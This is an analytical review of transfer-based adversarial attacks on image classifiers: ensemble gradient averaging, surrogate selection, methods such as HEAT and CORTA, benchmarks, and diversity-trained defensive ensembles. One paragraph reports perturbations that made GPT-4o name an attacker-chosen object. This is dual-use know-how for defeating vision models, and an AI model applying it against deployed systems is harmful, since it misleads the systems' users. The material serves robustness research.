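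Their individual results are better evidence for the role of features than the maps are. Against ordinary targets, the robust version of a surrogate did better in 27 of 32 pairs, and most of the exceptions were pairs of closely related models. Perturbations from the ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the larger DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while those from its robust version reduced it to 12.0%. Against the transformer ViT-B/16, the ordinary version reduced accuracy to 53.1% and the robust version to 34.6%. A surrogate is equally smooth whichever model it attacks, so smoothness can't explain why the ordinary version is better against one target and the robust version against the other. Shared features can explain this if related architectures learn some of the same fragile features and adversarial training removes them.

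### How much each factor explains

Gradient similarity and shared features are compatible explanations for transfer, because networks that respond to the same pixel patterns tend to have similar gradients. Whether smoothness improves transfer independently of both is still an open question, but the surrogates trained with an input-gradient penalty are good evidence that it does.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the success rates of all their surrogates. Smoothness and similarity together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette, depending on the target and budget. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and its own vulnerability to the attack raised these figures by at most five percentage points. This is a strong correlation, but the training methods it compares change many things at once.

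The relative importance of similarity and smoothness also changed with the size of the perturbation. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between success and similarity fell from 0.92 at 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. This would be expected if the success of a small perturbation depends on the gradient's starting direction, while that of a larger one also depends on the gradient staying steady. On ImageNette, the importance of similarity declined less consistently.

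Smoothness alone is a poor way to rank surrogates. Those trained with sharpness-aware minimisation were less smooth than those trained with a Jacobian penalty, but on CIFAR-10 they transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons. On ImageNette, they transferred worse in all 12. A ranking needs to consider both features and smoothness, because features determine which targets are sensitive to the surrogate's direction, and smoothness determines how far an attack can follow it. An attacker can measure a surrogate's smoothness without access to the target, but the surrogate's gradient similarity to the target depends on a model the attacker can't examine.

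## What do the explanations imply for attacks that combine surrogates?

An attacker who has several surrogates can average their gradients and perturb the input along the result. If the networks share some sensitivities, these appear in every gradient and remain in the average, while those specific to one network mostly cancel.

### How much averaging can help

Scale the gradients of $n$ surrogates and of the target to length 1, and suppose that any two of them have the same cosine $c$. The sum of the surrogates' gradients has a dot product of $nc$ with the target's gradient and a squared length of $n+n(n-1)c$, so the cosine between them is

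$$\cos\theta_n=\frac{nc}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)c}}=\frac{c\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}.$$

| Cosine between any two models | 1 surrogate | 4 | 20 | 64 | Limit, $\sqrt c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.263 | 0.296 | 0.316 |
| 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.077 |

As with two models, the required cosine in the linear case is the distance to the target's boundary divided by the budget. With $c=0.1$, an attack using one surrogate therefore needs a budget ten times that distance, and an attack using four needs 5.7 times. Adding more surrogates cannot reduce this below 3.2 times, because part of the target's gradient is not shared with any surrogate.

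Measured cosines can be much lower than 0.1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, found an average of 0.0062 among three ImageNet surrogates. At such low values, the cosine with the target grows almost in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so even the twentieth surrogate should help.

They also measured the cosine between the same three surrogates' averaged gradients at consecutive steps of the attack. It was only 0.0023, although each step changes a pixel value by at most 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. If that figure is right, the direction turns by almost 90 degrees at every step. The derivation assumes constant gradients, so we can use it to identify changes to an attack that should help, but not to predict success rates.

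### When extra surrogates do harm

The derivation also assumes that all gradients have the same length. In a two-class problem, the gradient of the usual loss is $-(1-p_y)\nabla m$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $m$ is the margin. A surrogate that is 99% sure of the correct label contributes its margin gradient multiplied by 0.01. One that the attack has already pushed down to 1% contributes it multiplied by 0.99. The surrogates that no longer need pushing can therefore dominate the sum. (He's OptMargin avoids this by ignoring copies that are already wrong.)

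In the example with $c=0.1$, if one of the four gradients is ten times as long as the others, the cosine between their sum and the target's gradient falls from 0.175 to 0.124, which removes most of the benefit of adding the other three. The effect is worse if gradients conflict. When two gradients have a cosine of $-0.2$ and the first is ten times as long as the second, following their sum makes the second surrogate more confident in the correct label.

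Averaging the logits instead of the losses partly solves the problem, because all the surrogates then share one factor $1-p_y$. A network with unusually large logits still has more influence on the average.

*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example on CIFAR-10 in which averaging loss gradients over more surrogates makes the attack less effective. The paper compares plain averaging with its own attack, HEAT, on three convolutional targets and three vision transformers.

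| Surrogates | Plain average, convolutional targets | Plain average, transformer targets | HEAT, convolutional targets | HEAT, transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional networks | 11.3% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 5.4% |
| Two transformers | 32.8% | 43.7% | 33.7% | 58.2% |
| All four | 17.4% | 10.0% | 35.8% | 47.0% |

Adding two convolutional networks to two transformers cut the success rate of plain averaging on transformer targets from 43.7% to 10.0%. This could not happen if the gradients had equal lengths and equal cosines. Either the convolutional networks' gradients were much longer or they conflicted with the transformers' gradients, and the success rates don't show which. Yang and colleagues mixed the same two types of network on ImageNet and saw no such harm. They averaged logits, which fits the explanation that gradient length caused the drop, although the two experiments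 differ in many other ways.

### Looking for the common direction

HEAT's design assumes that averaging fails because the surrogates' gradients diverge and because fixed weights don't reflect how useful each surrogate is. At each step, HEAT stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix and computes a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the matrix they account for. It adds the leading directions and takes a trial step along the sum. It then computes the surrogates' gradients at the new point and combines them with adaptive weights. A surrogate gets more weight if its perturbation also raises the other surrogates' losses.

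In the CIFAR-10 ablation, plain averaging fooled a mean of 12.96% of images across eight targets. The common direction alone raised this to 31.72%, the weighting by effect on other surrogates to 36.70%, and the full method, HEAT, to 40.31%. On ImageNet, HEAT reached 44.11%, compared with 18.37% for plain averaging and 38.32% for AdaEA, an earlier attack that also adapts the weights.

The common direction accounts for about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 gain, but the arithmetic does not strongly support shared sensitivities as the explanation. If four gradients have equal lengths and pairwise cosines of 0.1, the leading direction of the decomposition is the direction of their plain average. HEAT keeps enough directions to cover 70% of the total singular value, which is three in this case, and the other two contain only differences between the surrogates. The sum of the three has a cosine of 0.114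 with the target's gradient, against 0.175 for the plain average. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, and the published algorithm has no rule for choosing it, so the trial step could lower the losses as easily as raise them.

Some of the gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps from computing the gradients at a trial point instead of the current one. A weak baseline also contributed, since plain averaging seems to have usually failed even on the surrogates it was optimized against. In the ablation columns that apparently report results on the surrogates, it succeeded on only 22.67% of images, compared with 48.41% for HEAT.

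Adding momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients, raised the result for plain averaging from 16.87% to 44.59% on a slightly different set of CIFAR-10 targets. HEAT reached 45.42% without momentum and 63.07% with it, which is only 2.6 points above SVRE, an older attack that reduces the variation between the surrogates' gradients.

HEAT fooled the transformers on only 5.4% of images when both surrogates were convolutional. No way of combining the surrogates' gradients can make up for surrogates that don't respond to what the target responds to.

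### Surrogates from the same family

Surrogates may also resemble one another more than they resemble the target. If they have a cosine of $a$ with each other and $c$ with the target, the average has a cosine of

$$\frac{c\sqrt n}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)a}}$$

with the target. For $c=0.1$ and $a=0.5$, four surrogates give 0.126 instead of 0.175, and the limit falls from 0.316 to 0.141. The quirks of the family survive the averaging because all its members share them.

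Yang and colleagues averaged four networks from one family and compared them with a group of one ResNet, one VGG, one DenseNet and one DPN. Two of the eight targets belonged to the surrogate families, so these averages exclude them.

| Four surrogates | Average success on six other targets |
|---|---|
| VGG | 55.2% |
| ResNet | 65.6% |
| DPN | 67.4% |
| DenseNet | 69.9% |
| One of each | 71.9% |

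The mixed group was 7.4 points above the average family but only 2 points above the DenseNets. Diversity helped, but the choice of family mattered more, since the best and worst families were almost 15 points apart.

### Different surrogates at every step

Computing gradients for many surrogates at every step is slow, so Yang and colleagues' Selective Ensemble Attack draws a few at random from a larger pool each time. The design assumes that diversity among surrogates matters more over the whole attack than within one step.

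They tested this on four defended ImageNet models. Attacks that used the same three surrogates at every step fooled these models on 30.8% of images. Drawing three surrogates out of four at each step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. The fourth surrogate therefore helped about as much when it took part in most steps as when it took part in all of them. The averaging argument would lead us to expect this for an attack with momentum, because the running sum already averages over steps.

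When each step used four gradients from a pool of 20 surrogates, random draws beat four fixed surrogates by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight underlying attacks. The gain was 15.8 points for the simple momentum attack (72.6% to 88.4%) but only about 3 points for the two strongest attacks, which already succeeded on more than 92% of the images.

Another test compared rules for selecting two surrogates per step from a pool of 20. Drawing without repetition used all 20 in ten steps and reached 85.5%. Ordinary random drawing used about 13 different surrogates and reached 83.5%. A rule that optimised the probability of choosing each surrogate reached 83.0%, so using the whole pool helped more than optimising the selection.

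### How far the gains continue

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the one that compared five ImageNet networks in 2016, increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 64. They used targeted attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 on 100 images. They found that the success rate followed

$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C,$$

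where $T$ is the number of surrogates. Each doubling thus added about the same number of points.

No such law can hold indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. Yang and colleagues saw the gains slow after about 20 surrogates, but their untargeted attacks were already close to 100%. The averaging formula predicts similarly steady gains per doubling, but only over a limited range. With $c=0.1$, each doubling from 1 to 16 surrogates adds about 0.04 to the cosine, and the doubling from 32 to 64 adds less than 0.02. If the pairwise cosine is lower, the slowdown comes later.

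The clean logarithmic trend appeared only with attacks designed to reduce conflict between the surrogates. With ordinary momentum, success also rose with the number of surrogates, but more slowly. Liu and colleagues found that the averaged gradient shrank towards zero as they added networks, and they concluded that the attack stalled because the gradients conflicted.

However, a short average isn't enough to show that the gradients conflict. If 30 unit gradients all have a cosine of 0.006 with one another, none of them conflict, but their average has a length of only 0.20. The attack also rescales the average gradient and then uses only the signs of its components, so a short length alone shouldn't stall it. Measuring the cosine between each pair of gradients would show whether they oppose one another.

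The perturbations also looked more like the target class as the number of surrogates grew. This suggests that the features many networks share include visible parts of the object, although the evidence is a set of example pictures. It fits the finding that perturbations made on slightly robust surrogates transfer better than those made on ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the gap between the attack's average loss on all models and the best achievable average loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ if the surrogates are drawn independently from the same distribution as the targets. They concede that their surrogates don't meet this condition. Public networks share training images and design ideas, so 64 of them contain less independent information than 64 random draws would.

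### Flat solutions over diverse surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, drop the assumption that surrogates and targets come from the same distribution. They attribute failed transfer to the difference between the two distributions, and to perturbations that work only at one exact point. Their bound on the attack's expected loss on the target models, where lower is better for the attacker, has the form

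$$R_T(\hat x)\ \le\ R_{\hat S}(\hat x)+\text{sharpness}+\tfrac1{c_1}D(P_T\|P_S)+c_2r+\varepsilon_K.$$

$R_{\hat S}$ is the loss on the $K$ surrogates. Sharpness is how much that loss can rise when the adversarial image $\hat x$ moves by up to $\rho$. $D$ measures how differently the surrogate and target distributions respond to perturbations that work on the surrogates. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $r$ come from the definition of $D$, and $\varepsilon_K$ accounts for the finite number of surrogates.

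The bound explains why an attacker would want both flatness and diversity, but it guarantees nothing for a realistic attack. If $\rho$ equals the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon_K$ is about $\sqrt{0.35\,d/(2K)}$ for an image with $d$ pixel values. For a typical ImageNet input, this is above 1 unless the attacker has more than 26,000 surrogates, so the bound doesn't constrain a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. The attacker also can't calculate $D$, because it depends on the unknown targets.

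*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice based on a different argument. Its bound becomes tighter when the surrogates are more numerous, more diverse and, where the attack overfits, less complex.

Zheng and colleagues' attack uses four groups of surrogates: ordinary and adversarially trained versions of convolutional and transformer-like networks. Within each group, it saves several versions of a network during training. For each surrogate, it then finds the small extra change that best undoes the attack and adjusts the adversarial image so that the attack still works after that change.

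An earlier version of the attack searched for a single such change shared by all surrogates. Separate changes give a stricter test, because the average of the surrogates' individual worst cases is never less than the worst case of their average. Zheng and colleagues report that both the flatness and the diversity of the surrogates contributed to success, and that the attack outperformed 23 others. As with surrogate training, the two causes are difficult to separate completely, because a perturbation that works on four very different groups can depend only a little on one network's details.

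### One surrogate in place of many

If a perturbation fails because the target differs slightly from the surrogate, an attacker could imitate those differences on a single network. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) do this with an attack called CORTA in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*. They attribute failure to decision boundaries that vary between models and internal representations that diverge.

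To imitate a shifted boundary, CORTA considers small changes to the surrogate's weights. If each weight changes by random noise of variance $s^2$, the expected squared change in the logits is about

$$s^2\,\|\partial z/\partial w\|_F^2,$$

where the norm is the sum of the squared derivatives of every logit with respect to every weight. CORTA penalises this quantity, so it favours adversarial images whose wrong label doesn't depend on the exact weights. To imitate drifting representations, it randomly blends the activations of the clean image with those of the adversarial one and requires the attack to work on the blends as well.

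Li and colleagues' main figure is a gain of 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier method for one pair of models on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 as surrogate and the transformer Swin-B as target. They also report better results than ensemble attacks on other targets.

These results make it less likely that ensembles help only by adding features the first surrogate lacks. Slightly changing the weights of a ResNet-18 improved transfer to a transformer, even though it doesn't give the ResNet the features a transformer has learned. Part of the benefit must therefore come from making the attack depend less on details specific to the surrogate's function. But an improvement from the whole method doesn't show whether differences in boundaries or in representations were limiting transfer. Finding out would require switching off one kind of change at a time, on pairs of models known to differ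 mainly in one respect.

### Which gains survive a common test

The reported gains are hard to compare because each group chooses its own surrogates, targets and baseline. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. For most tests they used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 1,000 images and a maximum-norm budget of 16/255, and compared attacks only within the same category. Some published methods failed to beat established baselines.

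The reported averages for attacks that change the gradient calculation include the surrogate itself, which nearly every attack fools. With the surrogate excluded, ten-step FGSM succeeded on an average of 21.7% of images across twelve other models and defences, compared with 28.7% for single-step FGSM. Adding momentum raised the ten-step figure to 33.1%. A later method with an adaptive step size reached only 31.0%. Combining momentum with averaging the gradient over nearby images raised success to 48.8%.

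Averaging therefore still helps, even with one surrogate. The nearby images act like the shifted copies in OptMargin, and averaging over them cancels what changes from one point to the next. This also explains why an ensemble method can have less of an advantage when the underlying attack already averages in other ways.

The advantage of using more surrogates has held up better than the advantage of any particular formula for combining them. Ma and colleagues found that AdaEA beat plain averaging by 20 points on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues, who used a larger budget and stronger underlying attacks, found it 1.2 points better than averaging in one comparison and 0.7 points worse in another. CWA, the conflict-reducing method behind the logarithmic trend, was 0.6 points better in the first comparison and 14 points worse in the second.

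*TransferBench*, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tests ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including robust targets and unusual combinations of surrogates and targets. Existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings. Refining the perturbation with queries to the target brought little or no benefit, contrary to earlier claims.

Attacks that combine surrogates are particularly weak against robust targets. Liu and colleagues raised success rates against two adversarially trained models by more than 20 points by adding ordinary surrogates, but both models had been trained with early forms of the method. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the success rate of LGV, which builds many variants of one surrogate, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020. If robust networks no longer rely on fragile features, averaging more surrogates that do won't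 help much.

Commercial systems add other unknowns, such as the training data, the labels and any processing of the image before classification. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao and colleagues ran a large study of transfer attacks on commercial cloud image services. No surrogate architecture was best in every case, and simpler surrogates did not reliably transfer better, contrary to some laboratory results.

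Newer ensemble attacks have done better against some commercial models. Liu and colleagues used twelve versions of CLIP as surrogates for chatbots that accept images. At 8/255, GPT-4o mentioned the chosen wrong object in 58% of cases when it was "cat" and 22% when it was "car". At 16/255, the figures were 99% and 52%. These systems date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. If the chatbots' image encoders learned from captions, as CLIP did, the surrogates may also have had an advantage that ImageNet classifiers lack.

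### Ensembles built to disagree

A defender can use the averaging argument in reverse by training several networks whose vulnerabilities overlap as little as possible. Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), with a training loss that penalises gradients that are similar across the networks.

Diversity among the networks in an ensemble can block transfer from a single network, but it adds little protection against a direct attack. Suppose three networks classify an image by majority vote, their gradients are perpendicular, and each boundary is a distance $r$ from the image. A perturbation computed on one network then has no first-order effect on the other two. But an attacker with access to all three can move $r$ along two of the gradients and fool both networks with a perturbation of length $1.41r$. Even if the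 gradients point 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero, a perturbation of length $2r$ fools two of the three.

DVERGE (2020) tries to make the members of an ensemble rely on different non-robust features. It alters a photograph slightly until one member responds as if it were a different image, then trains the other members to give the altered photograph its original label. This teaches them to ignore the features that misled the first member. The ensembles resisted transferred perturbations much better than they resisted direct attacks, as expected from the geometry.

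Diversity by itself has held up poorly as a defence under stronger tests. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined in 2020 was an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions, and it lost most of its claimed robustness under a better attack. The reduced transfer in DVERGE is still evidence that the photographs do not force every accurate classifier to rely on the same non-robust features, because training separated the ensemble members' vulnerabilities while keeping them accurate.
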